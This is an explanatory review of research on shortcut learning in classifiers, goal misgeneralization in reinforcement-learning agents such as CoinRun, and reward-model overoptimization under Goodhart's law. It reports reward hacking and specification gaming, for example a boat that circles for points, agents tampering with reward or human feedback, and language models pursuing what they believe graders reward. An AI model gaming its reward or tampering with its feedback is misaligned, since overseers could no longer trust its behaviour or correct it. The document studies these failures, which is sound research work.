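Knowing the hospital improved the pneumonia detector's score because the lungs alone were not enough to diagnose every case. Classifiers also learn shortcuts when the intended feature is enough to label every example correctly. Harshay Shah and colleagues showed this in 2020 with a test that *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits. Each picture had two halves, one showing a handwritten 0 or 1 and the other a car or a truck. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to label every picture correctly. Replacing the vehicle did not change the trained networks' answers, which depended entirely on the digit. Larger networks and several standard remedies made no difference.

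In the newer analysis, which looked only at the networks' strongest internal components, the networks generally did respond to the vehicle half. But their answers still followed the digit, which is simpler to recognize. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias, although they disagree about how to measure simplicity.

### Reliable features and easy features

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, avoided that disagreement by separating a feature's predictivity, which is how often it gives the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated their own data, so they could set the two independently.

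Each example had a label of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, z_c for the core (intended) feature and z_s for the shortcut. The sign of z_c matched the label 90% of the time, and the sign of z_s matched it equally often or less often. The network received neither number directly. Its input was a list of 100 numbers,

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c,

where w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1. Raising α_s makes the shortcut a larger part of the input without making it more reliable.

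After training each network on 3,200 examples, Hermann and colleagues tested it on a grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c, including many in which the two signs disagreed. If ŷ is the network's answer, its reliance on the shortcut is

|average of ŷ · sign(z_s)| − |average of ŷ · sign(z_c)|.

This measure of reliance is 1 for a network that follows only the shortcut and −1 for one that follows only the core feature. Some reliance on the shortcut can be sensible, because two imperfect features may predict better than one. Hermann and colleagues therefore subtracted the reliance of the best possible classifier for the same data from the network's reliance, and called the difference the shortcut bias.

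Suppose the shortcut alone is right 85% of the time and the core feature alone is right 90% of the time. With the correlation used between the two features, the best classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times the shortcut's weight and is right 90.7% of the time. A network that follows mainly the shortcut therefore loses accuracy even on new data from the same source.

When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one, and with enough amplification they relied on it even when it was less predictive. In a test with a shortcut that was 85% predictive and amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, the bias toward the shortcut grew with the number of layers. Linear networks showed little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

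Experiments with images gave similar results. A network classified scenes containing a square, whose colour was the core feature, and a circle, whose colour was the shortcut. Enlarging the circle increased the network's bias towards the shortcut. In bird pictures, shrinking the background or removing its colour made networks more accurate on birds shown against the wrong background.

Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for very wide networks with one nonlinear hidden layer. A feature's influence depends on its amplification multiplied by μ, the distance of each class's average from zero. A shortcut with 85% predictivity has a μ of 1.04, and a core feature with 90% has a μ of 1.28, so the shortcut should have more influence once its amplification exceeds the core feature's by a factor of about 1.24. This threshold is a rough guide at best, because the derivation uses several approximations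 and the difference between the features appears only in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure.

### Why small weights favour the larger feature

The core feature in those experiments was wrong 10% of the time. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied the case where it is never wrong. They use margins to explain why models still prefer the shortcut. An example's margin is its label, +1 or −1, times the model's output, so it is positive when the answer is right and grows as the model becomes more confident in that answer.

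Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, falls toward zero as margins grow. Any rule that labels all the training examples correctly can therefore get as close to zero loss as desired if its weights are large enough. For a linear model, gradient descent still heads toward just one of these rules, the max-margin solution, which gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest sum of squared weights.

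Suppose the shortcut is 3 for one label and −3 for the other, the correct feature is 1 and −1, and both always agree with the label in training. With weights w_s and w_c, every example has the margin

3w_s + w_c.

The smallest weights that make this equal 1 are (0.3, 0.1), whose squares add up to 0.1. Using only the correct feature would take weights of (0, 1), whose squares add up to 1. With the smaller weights, the shortcut supplies 0.9 of each margin and the correct feature supplies 0.1. When the shortcut flips, the margin becomes −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8, and the model gets every such example wrong.

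Both features are equally reliable in each row of this table, but the result depends on the size of the shortcut relative to the correct feature.

| Size of shortcut | Smallest weights (shortcut, correct feature) | Margin when the shortcut flips |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | (0.3, 0.1) | −0.8 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |
| 1/3 | (0.3, 0.9) | 0.8 |

Gradient descent finds these weights because each step changes a weight in proportion to the size of its input. In the first row, weights that start at zero have a ratio of 3 to 1 after one step. Further training makes the model more confident but doesn't change the ratio.

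The small bias of Hermann and colleagues' linear networks is consistent with this. The two classes overlapped in their data, so no linear rule could label everything correctly, and a single rule minimized the loss. Tripling a feature's size then cuts its best weight to a third and leaves the predictions unchanged. Once a linear model is fully trained, a feature's size matters only if several rules tie for the lowest loss.

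Unlike the worked example, Puli and colleagues' experiment used a shortcut that was sometimes wrong in training. Each of the 1,000 training examples had 300 inputs: a shortcut of size 10 that matched the label 90% of the time, a correct feature of size 1 that always matched it, and 298 inputs of noise. A linear model labelled every training example correctly, with a loss of about one billionth. On test data in which the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time, the model's accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing.

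### Flipped examples that cure a small model

About 100 of those 1,000 training examples contradicted the shortcut. In the two-feature model, one such example would be enough to remove the shortcut's influence. It adds the requirement −3w_s + w_c ≥ 1 to the existing one, 3w_s + w_c ≥ 1. Adding the two gives w_c ≥ 1, so the smallest possible weights (w_s, w_c) are (0, 1). In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) pointed out as a puzzle that the simplest version of the problem does not produce the failure that real classifiers show.

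Part of their answer is that the cure is slow. Suppose a fraction p of the training examples agree with the shortcut. Early in training, all examples have about the same loss, so the majority pushes the shortcut's weight up. Under the exponential loss, a close relative of cross-entropy, the shortcut's contribution in the two-feature model then settles near

½ ln(p/(1 − p)),

which is 2.3 when p is 0.99. The correct feature's contribution keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of training time. Flipped examples stay wrong until it passes 2.3, and after that, halving the shortcut's relative influence means roughly squaring the training time.

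To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues took a balanced set of images and copied those that agreed with the shortcut until they outnumbered the others ten to one. The copies left the max-margin solution unchanged, but networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the shortcut.

### Memorizing the exceptions

A large network also has another way to fit flipped examples. A photograph contains many details that occur in no other photograph, and a model with enough parameters can use them to memorize its label. Suppose each training example has one private feature of size 10, and five examples are flipped. A model that uses only the shortcut gives it a weight of 1/3. Each flipped example then has a margin of −1, and its private feature must add 2, which takes a weight of 0.2. The sum of squared weights is

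1/9 + 5 × 0.2² = 0.31,

compared with 1 for the correct feature alone. Memorizing takes smaller weights as long as there are at most 22 flipped examples. The model gets new flipped examples wrong, because it has learned nothing about their private features.

Puli and colleagues prove a similar result for noise. The max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the correct feature if the shortcut is large enough, there are few enough flipped examples and there are enough noise inputs. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples.

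Nagarajan and colleagues found another reason in real images. A linear classifier needs larger weights to separate more digit images by shape, perhaps because larger collections contain more difficult cases. It needs much smaller weights to separate only the flipped images by shape, and it can use the shortcut for the rest. If r is the size of the weights needed for the flipped images divided by the size needed for all the images, a shortcut of size 1 gets a weight of at least 1 − 2√r, which is 0.6 when r = 0.04.

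In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) observed memorization in networks trained to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Few of the blond people were men, so the researchers weighted the loss to make each combination of hair colour and gender count equally. On the combination with the most errors, the smallest network misclassified 25.6% of new photographs. Networks large enough to fit every training photograph misclassified more than 60%, although their average error was lower.

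Weighting fails here because a linear model that can fit every example has the same max-margin solution however the examples are weighted. Discarding photographs until every group was equally small worked much better, because it left fewer photographs that fit the shortcut and so less to gain from learning it. A large network trained on the remaining 3.4% of the data had an error of 15.1% on its worst group.

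In that paper's theoretical model, unlike Puli and colleagues', the core feature is noisier than the shortcut. A rule based on the core feature therefore has to memorize some examples from every group, while one based on the shortcut has to memorize only the exceptions to the shortcut. Because the core feature is noisy, the shortcut would help to predict the training labels even without memorization.

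### Changing the loss or the optimizer

If the max-margin solution causes shortcut learning, a loss that favours equal margins should reduce it. In the two-feature model with one flipped example, equal margins require 3w_s + w_c = −3w_s + w_c, so w_s must be 0. Puli and colleagues tested four losses that stop rewarding a margin once it is large enough. In their linear experiment, one raised test accuracy to nearly 100%.

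On the celebrity photographs, accuracy for the worst group rose from 72.8% with ordinary training to between 79.4% and 82.8%. It also improved on bird pictures and a test of toxic comments. Each figure averages only two runs, and changing the learning rate and the penalty on large weights could shift ordinary training's worst-group accuracy on the celebrity photographs by more than 20 points. Puli and colleagues suggest that good choices of these settings also keep margins from growing too far.

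Later work has narrowed the claim about margins. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show that a very strong penalty on large outputs makes a linear model behave as if it had been fitted by squared error, and that such a model can still rely on the shortcut. Their examples form clusters, most of which fit the shortcut. If the cluster centres are at right angles and at distance 1 from the origin, a cluster with a share π of the data gets a weight of

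π/(π + σ²)

in its own direction, where σ² is the average variance within clusters. With shares of 90% and 10%, the weights are 0.99 and 0.91 when the variance is 0.01, but 0.47 and 0.09 when it is 1.

The two results can both be right, because penalizing large margins helps when the correct feature is exact but helps less when it varies from example to example. In Lim and colleagues' setting, the rule that relies on the shortcut is also the best linear fit by squared error, so it does better than the alternatives on the training objective.

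The choice of optimizer can also matter. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared plain gradient descent with Adam on the same small network, data and loss. Gradient descent produced a straight boundary between the classes that used only one of two informative inputs, while Adam produced a bent boundary that used both and was closer to the best possible classifier. Adam also did better on six benchmarks with shortcuts. But Adam does not always prevent reliance on shortcuts. On separable data, it makes a linear model's largest weight as small as possible, which gives weights of (0.25, 0.25) in the worked example and a margin of −0.5 when the shortcut flips.

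In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) argue that randomness in training matters too. In their model, computing each update from all the data favours the shortcut, while computing it from small random batches favours the core feature. Smaller batches also reduced the shortcut bias in their experiment with coloured digits. Their proof assumes the network already contains separate parts for the two features, so it does not explain how those parts arise.

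### When the shortcut scores lower

In the worked example, the shortcut rule and the correct rule both label every training example correctly, and both can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. Pressure toward a better score therefore cannot explain why a network learns one rather than the other. In some other experiments, networks learned a shortcut even though the correct rule would have scored better.

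In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) built such a task from parities. A parity feature depends on whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of bits is odd or even, and it becomes harder to learn as the subset grows. Each example had five easy features that were right 60% of the time and one harder feature that was always right. With 8,000 training examples, both simple networks and Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, fitted the training data almost perfectly, but neither learned to use the perfect feature once its subset was large enough.

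Paren then supplied new examples at every step, so memorizing them was useless. The simple networks improved, but the Transformers often did worse and sometimes learned almost nothing. If the five easy features err independently, a majority vote among them is right only about 68% of the time, so a network that misses the perfect feature scores far below the best possible. More or better optimization should help in this case. The comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture, because the Transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings.

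### Is a large margin an objective in its own right?

Someone who thinks optimization pressure explains every case could reply that gradient descent has a second, unstated objective, which is to keep the weights small. A linear model trained with a penalty on squared weights approaches the max-margin solution as the penalty shrinks to zero. On this view, the two rules in the worked example do not tie, because the correct feature alone needs a sum of squared weights of 1 and the shortcut-heavy rule needs only 0.1.

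This reply is partly right. Many researchers do include such a penalty, known as weight decay, which makes the preference for small weights part of the stated objective. The shortcut-heavy rule then scores better. Limiting the size of the weights has the same effect. If the squared weights must add up to 1, for example, the shortcut-heavy rule has a cross-entropy loss of 0.04, compared with 0.31 for the correct feature alone.

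Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose a more general hidden objective. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels, with a total cost of

L + N × D.

The total number of bits for a rule is L + ND, where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of examples, and D is the average number of extra bits per example caused by the rule's errors. Suppose a shortcut has L = 100 and D = 0.5, and the correct rule has L = 1,100 and D = 0. The shortcut has the smaller total below 2,000 examples, and the correct rule does above that. If the shortcut is also perfect in training, its D is 0 and its total stays smaller no matter how much similar data is added.

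This account also predicts that more data can do harm. A complicated rule that recognizes where each example came from may predict the training labels better than the correct rule, and with enough data this advantage outweighs its complexity. Marty and colleagues tested these predictions on digits with misleading colours and hidden watermarks, and the networks switched features in the order the theory predicted. These results support the theory better than an after-the-fact description would, since one can always find some quantity that a chosen rule maximizes.

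Even so, an implicit objective of this kind is a form of inductive bias. In the linear example, measuring the shortcut in different units or replacing gradient descent with Adam changes the implicit objective, although the stated loss and the information in the data stay the same. More training also doesn't make the failure more likely in this example. Without flipped examples, the ratio of the weights never changes. With one flipped example and no private features to memorize, further training gradually removes the shortcut's influence.

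Calling the bias an objective also obscures how the designer could fix it. The boat in *Coast Runners* got more reward by circling, so its designers had to change the game or its rewards. In the two-feature example, the designer could keep the loss and either shrink the shortcut from 3 to 1/3 or add a single flipped example and train for longer.

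## CoinRun: a correct reward and the wrong goal

Two rules can also earn the same reward during training in reinforcement learning, even when the reward is exactly what the designers intended. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agents mostly ran past it to the end of the level.

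### How often the agents missed the coin

Each agent received only the screen image as input. Its reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which ended the level, and zero for anything else. Langosco and colleagues trained the agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels. The coin was in the same position in every level, although the levels otherwise varied a great deal.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so its success rate means little without a comparison. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.1% of them. A policy that only ran or jumped to the right, at random, got it in 55.5%. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's small lead plausibly came from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck.

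Shah and colleagues ran a more direct test in their own replication, which used a different algorithm and ten training runs. When they made the coin invisible, the agents earned almost the same reward as before. Langosco and colleagues, however, found that their agents missed the coin less often than agents that could not see it would have, so the coin may have had some influence, but not much.

Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, which greatly reduced the failure. More random levels reduced it further. The advantage of seeking the coin was tiny in the 2% condition. Suppose an agent that runs right finishes every ordinary level and hits a moved coin 55.5% of the time. Its average reward is

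10 × (0.98 + 0.02 × 0.555) = 9.91,

compared with 10 for an agent that always gets the coin. Shah and colleagues found that the new positions did not even have to cover the whole level. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth also found coins elsewhere.

### A tie that the reward could not break

The boat in *Coast Runners* earned more by circling than by racing. In the original CoinRun levels, running to the end and seeking the coin both earned 10, so the reward did not distinguish between them. Under the reward used in training, the boat's behaviour scores very well, while an agent that runs past a moved coin scores zero. Langosco and colleagues use this contrast to separate a misspecified reward from goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what it was trained for.

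CoinRun most closely resembles the earlier case of the network that distinguished stars from moons by their position. In both experiments, the training data fit both the intended rule and another one, and the learner's inductive bias determined which it learned. Langosco and colleagues also make this connection, and suggest that agents will tend to learn goals that are simpler than the intended one or that provide more frequent reward.

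The CoinRun agent learned two different substitutes for the coin. Its network had one output that selected actions and another, called the critic, that predicted future reward. The critic's predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and seeing a coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then let the agent pass through the end wall. It did so all 114 times it reached the wall, although the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall. The actions fitted "move right" and the predictions fitted "be next to the wall", which had worked equally well in training.

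### Following a bad guide

Shah and colleagues describe a case that nobody had designed to fail. An agent in a simulated three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in an order it was not given. It gained reward for each correct visit and lost reward for each wrong one. During training, a second program often accompanied the agent and visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it.

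The researchers then replaced the guide with one that went in a wrong order. The agent still followed it, steering skilfully around obstacles while its total reward fell further below zero. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though its inputs included the rewards it had just received. Training had never rewarded following itself, but it did include an extra task of predicting where the guide was, which may have made following easier to learn.

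Shah and colleagues contrast this with a case where they turned the agent's view upside down. The agent got stuck and did nothing coherent, which they count as a loss of capability. Their definition of goal misgeneralization requires that the system could still do the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little tuning, and that its behaviour there fits some other goal. The definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally.

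### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

Saying that inductive bias determines which of the equally rewarded goals an agent learns explains little unless someone can predict the result. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to do this for 298 agents. Each agent learned to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, and some then learned to reach a second object. Brown and Young then offered the agents pairs of objects, in 276 combinations, and recorded which object each agent reached first.

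The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, and these scores predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and agents continued to favour features of their first goal after training on the second.

Brown and Young predict such preferences with a small model in which every feature has a salience. In its simplest form, where training on one feature does not affect another, a new object's value is a fraction of the training goal's value. The fraction is the sum of the squared saliences of the features the object shares with the goal, divided by the same sum over all the goal's features. Suppose shape has a salience of 3 and colour 1, and the agent trained on red crosses. A black cross then gets 9/10 of the goal's value and a red ring 1/10, so the agent should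 prefer the black cross.

These are the same proportions as in the classifier with a shortcut of size 3 and a correct feature of size 1, because both calculations find the smallest weights that reach a required total. This is the most specific link so far between the two fields, although Brown and Young's model summarises behaviour and is not derived from the agents' networks.

When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, the model also predicted the preferences of agents with two. But the saliences have to come from observing similar agents first, and they may not carry over to other settings. Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to the convolutional networks they used. Langosco and colleagues also used convolutional networks and PPO, but their agent preferred color. It had learned to reach a yellow line, and when it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line,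 it went to the gem 89% of the time.

### When a few informative levels are not enough

The share of levels needed to teach the intended goal varies between environments, and CoinRun's 2% is not always enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained agents in three grid worlds and varied the share of levels in which the intended goal and a substitute called for different behaviour. In one world, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training, the mouse learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of levels. The second world also required about 10%, and the third about 1%.

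If returns lie between 0 and 1, and the two goals differ in a share α of levels, an agent pursuing the substitute goal loses at most α on average. Training that stops within α of the best possible return can therefore produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal. The intended goal scores higher here, unlike in the original CoinRun levels, so better optimization should help. Much longer training did help in the third world, but only slightly.

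Abdel Sadek and colleagues had more success by changing which levels the agent trained on. Their methods look for levels with high regret, the difference between the best possible return and the agent's own. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so it gets more of those levels. When regret was calculated exactly, the strongest method worked in all three worlds, even when only 1 level in 100,000 distinguished the right goal from the wrong one. When regret was estimated, it did worse than ordinary training in one world, which shows how much the method depends on knowing the best possible return.

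### Copying a driver's brake light

Supervised learning can produce similar failures in control tasks. In behavioural cloning, a network learns to predict an expert's action from what the expert saw, then acts on its own predictions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking from the light, but when it drives, the light stays off until the network itself brakes.

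If an expert repeats the previous frame's action 98% of the time, a network that copies the previous action is right on 98% of recorded frames. But if the network starts a drive without braking, it will never brake. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes this "copycat problem" as widespread.

de Haan and colleagues tested the idea by adding the previous action to the inputs in several control tasks. In the game Pong, this lowered the network's error on recorded play it had not seen but also lowered its score when it played. They also cite another team's driving simulation, in which a network that saw the car's past path predicted the expert better than one that did not. On the road it needed 2.9 interventions on average, compared with 1.3.

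These networks resemble the pneumonia detector more than the CoinRun agent, because the misleading input improved their score on data like the training data. More recordings of the same kind would not remove that advantage. De Haan and colleagues instead trained one network to act on any chosen subset of its inputs. They selected a subset by asking the expert about situations where different subsets led to different actions, or by letting the network act and measuring its reward.

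### The line runs through reinforcement learning

The CoinRun agent and the boat both learned by reinforcement learning, but they needed different fixes. Adding new levels fixed the CoinRun agent without any change to the reward. More races on the same track would only have given the boat more practice at circling. This groups CoinRun with the stars and moons case, where the designers could also have kept the objective and added examples, and the boat with CycleGAN, which more photographs would not have fixed.

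Sorting failures by learning method therefore separates cases that share a remedy. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) likewise groups CoinRun with the pneumonia detector, and adds language models that pursue whatever they believe their grader rewards. Shah and colleagues also count the pneumonia detector as goal misgeneralization. That grouping is reasonable for choosing a remedy, but it includes both shortcuts that scored exactly as well as the intended behavior in training and shortcuts that scored higher.

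### Was the reward really correct?

One can object that the reward in CoinRun was incomplete. The agent was rewarded only on levels where the coin lay at the end, so the rewards fit the goal "reach the end" as well as "get the coin". If the choice of levels counts as part of the specification, as Krakovna and colleagues count the simulator, then CoinRun's specification was faulty and goal misgeneralization is the same thing as specification gaming.

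The objection is right about the rewards the agent received. But the designers had also written a rule that gives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin wherever it is, and this rule was already correct for the new levels. Shah and colleagues therefore distinguish incorrect feedback from feedback that is correct but fits several goals.

Adding the missing situations, scoring them with the unchanged rule and training again can usually show which of the two descriptions is right. If the failure disappears, the rule was adequate and the training data were not. If it persists after thorough training, the rule itself favours the failure. In CoinRun, the failure disappears when 2% of the levels are changed. The missing information can be very small. Armstrong and colleagues used their company's proprietary algorithm, which they were promoting, to construct two candidate rewards from unlabelled new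 levels. A person then picked the right one, and after further training the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels.

The test works only if the rule covers the new situations. A reward for reaching a yellow line does not determine whether a red line or a yellow gem is better, so in that maze the specification was incomplete. The same problem arises with human ratings. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training may have contained few harmful questions, so that "be informative" fitted the ratings as well as "be helpful and harmless". But the raters were told to put helpfulness first, and may have preferred such answers. Deciding between these explanations would require the ratings that harmful answers received. One of the model's developers guessed that those ratings were noisy.

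In some cases, adding the missing situations would turn one problem into the other. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent trained on labels that are always correct. The agent may learn to predict the truth or to predict what the human engineer would say, and both score perfectly. The two differ only in cases the engineer would get wrong. If the engineer labels those cases too, predicting the engineer will score better than predicting the truth, and the objective will no longer be correct.

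## One reward model, several ways of optimizing it

To train InstructGPT, OpenAI first used its raters' judgments to fit a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. It then trained the language model to score well on that network. Reward models are well suited to comparing optimizers because researchers can hold one fixed and optimize its score in several ways. In many of these experiments, the answers get better at first and then worse while their scores keep rising, which researchers call overoptimization.

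### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Overoptimization is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who argued in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen:

- **Regressional:** The proxy is the goal plus noise, so choosing a high score also means choosing lucky noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone.
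- **Extremal:** Selection leads into a region where the proxy and the goal are related differently. Wind speed changes with height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer.
- **Causal:** Someone raises the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal, like a teacher who simply changes the grades.
- **Adversarial:** Another agent exploits the proxy for its own ends. In a story that may not be true, the British in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill.

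The regressional and extremal variants of Goodhart's law require only selection, and Manheim and Garrabrant mention evolution as a form of selection. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also counts overfitting in supervised learning as an instance of the law. Goodhart's law therefore covers all three methods, but it is so broad that citing it explains little.

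*Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* (Krakovna and Kumar, 2019) assigns AI failures to these variants. It classes specification gaming as extremal. In the boat race, following the track is only a local maximum of the reward, and circling is the global maximum. It also classes side effects as extremal. A robot whose reward ignores a vase earns the same whether or not it breaks the vase, so the intended behaviour is one of many that maximize the reward. Tampering, in which an agent interferes with its reward function or with the human feedback behind it, is classed as causal. Krakovna and Kumar are unsure where regressional failures end and extremal ones begin, and they think adversarial failures could occur almost anywhere.

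The boat and the vase are both labelled extremal, but optimization pressure alone favours only the boat's behaviour. Circling scored higher than racing, whereas breaking the vase scores the same as leaving it whole.

### What noise alone can do

The regressional variant can be calculated exactly. Suppose each candidate has a true quality and a measurement error, both drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its score is their sum. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates has an expected score of about 3.5. Quality and error have the same distribution, so each contributes half of that on average, or about 1.8.

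The score therefore overstates the winner's quality by a factor of two. But the winner's expected quality still rises with the number of candidates, from 1.1 with 10 to 1.8 with 100 and 2.3 with 1,000. Noisier measurement slows this improvement without reversing it. If the error has nine times the variance of quality, quality makes up only a tenth of the winner's score, but the winner among 100 candidates still has an expected quality of 0.8. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional variant is just unavoidable error and not what Goodhart's law is about. That seems fair, since more selection never lowers expected quality in this example.

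A reversal needs something more, possibly errors that are occasionally enormous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, for which the chance of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential. If this chance is 1/x², the largest error among 10,000 candidates is typically above 100, while hardly any candidate has a quality above 4. The candidate with the largest error therefore usually wins, whatever its quality. As selection gets stronger, the winner's expected quality falls back to the average of all candidates.

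Selection cannot bring quality below that average if errors are independent of quality, because the better of two candidates with the same error still scores higher. Selection can lower quality only if large errors tend to occur in low-quality candidates.

Heavy tails also undermine the usual safeguard, a penalty on KL divergence from the original model. Suppose the original model's answers earn a reward above x with probability 1/x². Training could raise the frequency of answers with rewards above 10,000 from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1,000. The average reward would rise by at least 10 with a KL divergence of only about 0.01, and the other 99.9% of answers would be no better than before.

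Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the rewards from two open reward models, using tens of thousands of text samples and a search for unusually high-scoring sequences. The rewards were consistent with light tails, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed too. They therefore suspect that real overoptimization occurs because error and quality are not independent. Error and quality are also dependent in the earlier Price equation example, where the exploit has a proxy score of 1 and a true value of 0.

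### A large reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first extensive measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters instead. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then optimized a language model against the proxies and tracked the scores the gold model gave its answers.

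They used two methods. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from an unchanged language model and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning, in this case PPO, changes the model itself. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score gained was approximately

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

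The constants α and β depend on the proxy model and differ between the two methods. Both curves rise and then fall, but the reinforcement learning curve falls more gradually. With best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence.

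The KL divergence of best-of-n depends only on the number of samples, n, and equals log n − (n − 1)/n. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for example, the gold score would peak at about 150 samples and return to its starting level at about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

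Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to make them worse. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted by gold score against proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods have optimized. The same caution applies to the short-answer experiment, where ES models stayed closer to the original model than GRPO models did.

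Larger proxy models and more comparisons made the decline in gold score less severe. A larger language model did not make it worse. When Gao and colleagues replaced a model of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion, the only two sizes they tested, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

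Independent, normally distributed noise cannot explain the decline, as the earlier example showed. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to the extremal variant, though they did not test this explanation separately. For example, if longer answers are always better in the comparisons, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and the language model may then write answers far longer than any in the comparisons.

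If it is right, overoptimization combines two of the earlier failures, because the reward model, like the network that sorted stars from moons, learns a shortcut, and the language model, like the boat, exploits it.

This also suggests a remedy, which is to collect new comparisons as the language model changes. Suppose training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model each time. If the constants stay the same and distances add up, the gold score becomes

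k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k),

a gain of βd log k over a single round. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction but did not test it. The remedy resembles moving the coin in some of the CoinRun levels, because it adds examples from new situations and labels them by the same rule. It would not correct any difference between the gold model and real people, which the experiment also leaves out.

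*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) proposes a law that includes the amount of data. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, performance is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K).

In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the law fits both best-of-n and a method that reweights the model's answers. Performance rises with K and levels off once K exceeds log M, whereas in Gao and colleagues' formulas it eventually falls. More data raises this ceiling very slowly. Doubling the ceiling requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from 10,000 to 10 quadrillion.

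### Sampling too many answers

Best-of-n leaves the language model unchanged, so it can return only answers that the model could already write. It can still make the results much worse. Suppose a scorer ranks answers correctly except that the top 5% are worthless. Let the quality of every other answer be its percentile in the ranking, from 0 to 0.95. The expected quality of the best of n is then

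n/(n + 1) × 0.95ⁿ⁺¹.

This is 0.45 for a single answer and 0.62 for the best of 4, but it falls to 0.07 for the best of 50 because a group of 50 has a 92% chance of including a worthless answer. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

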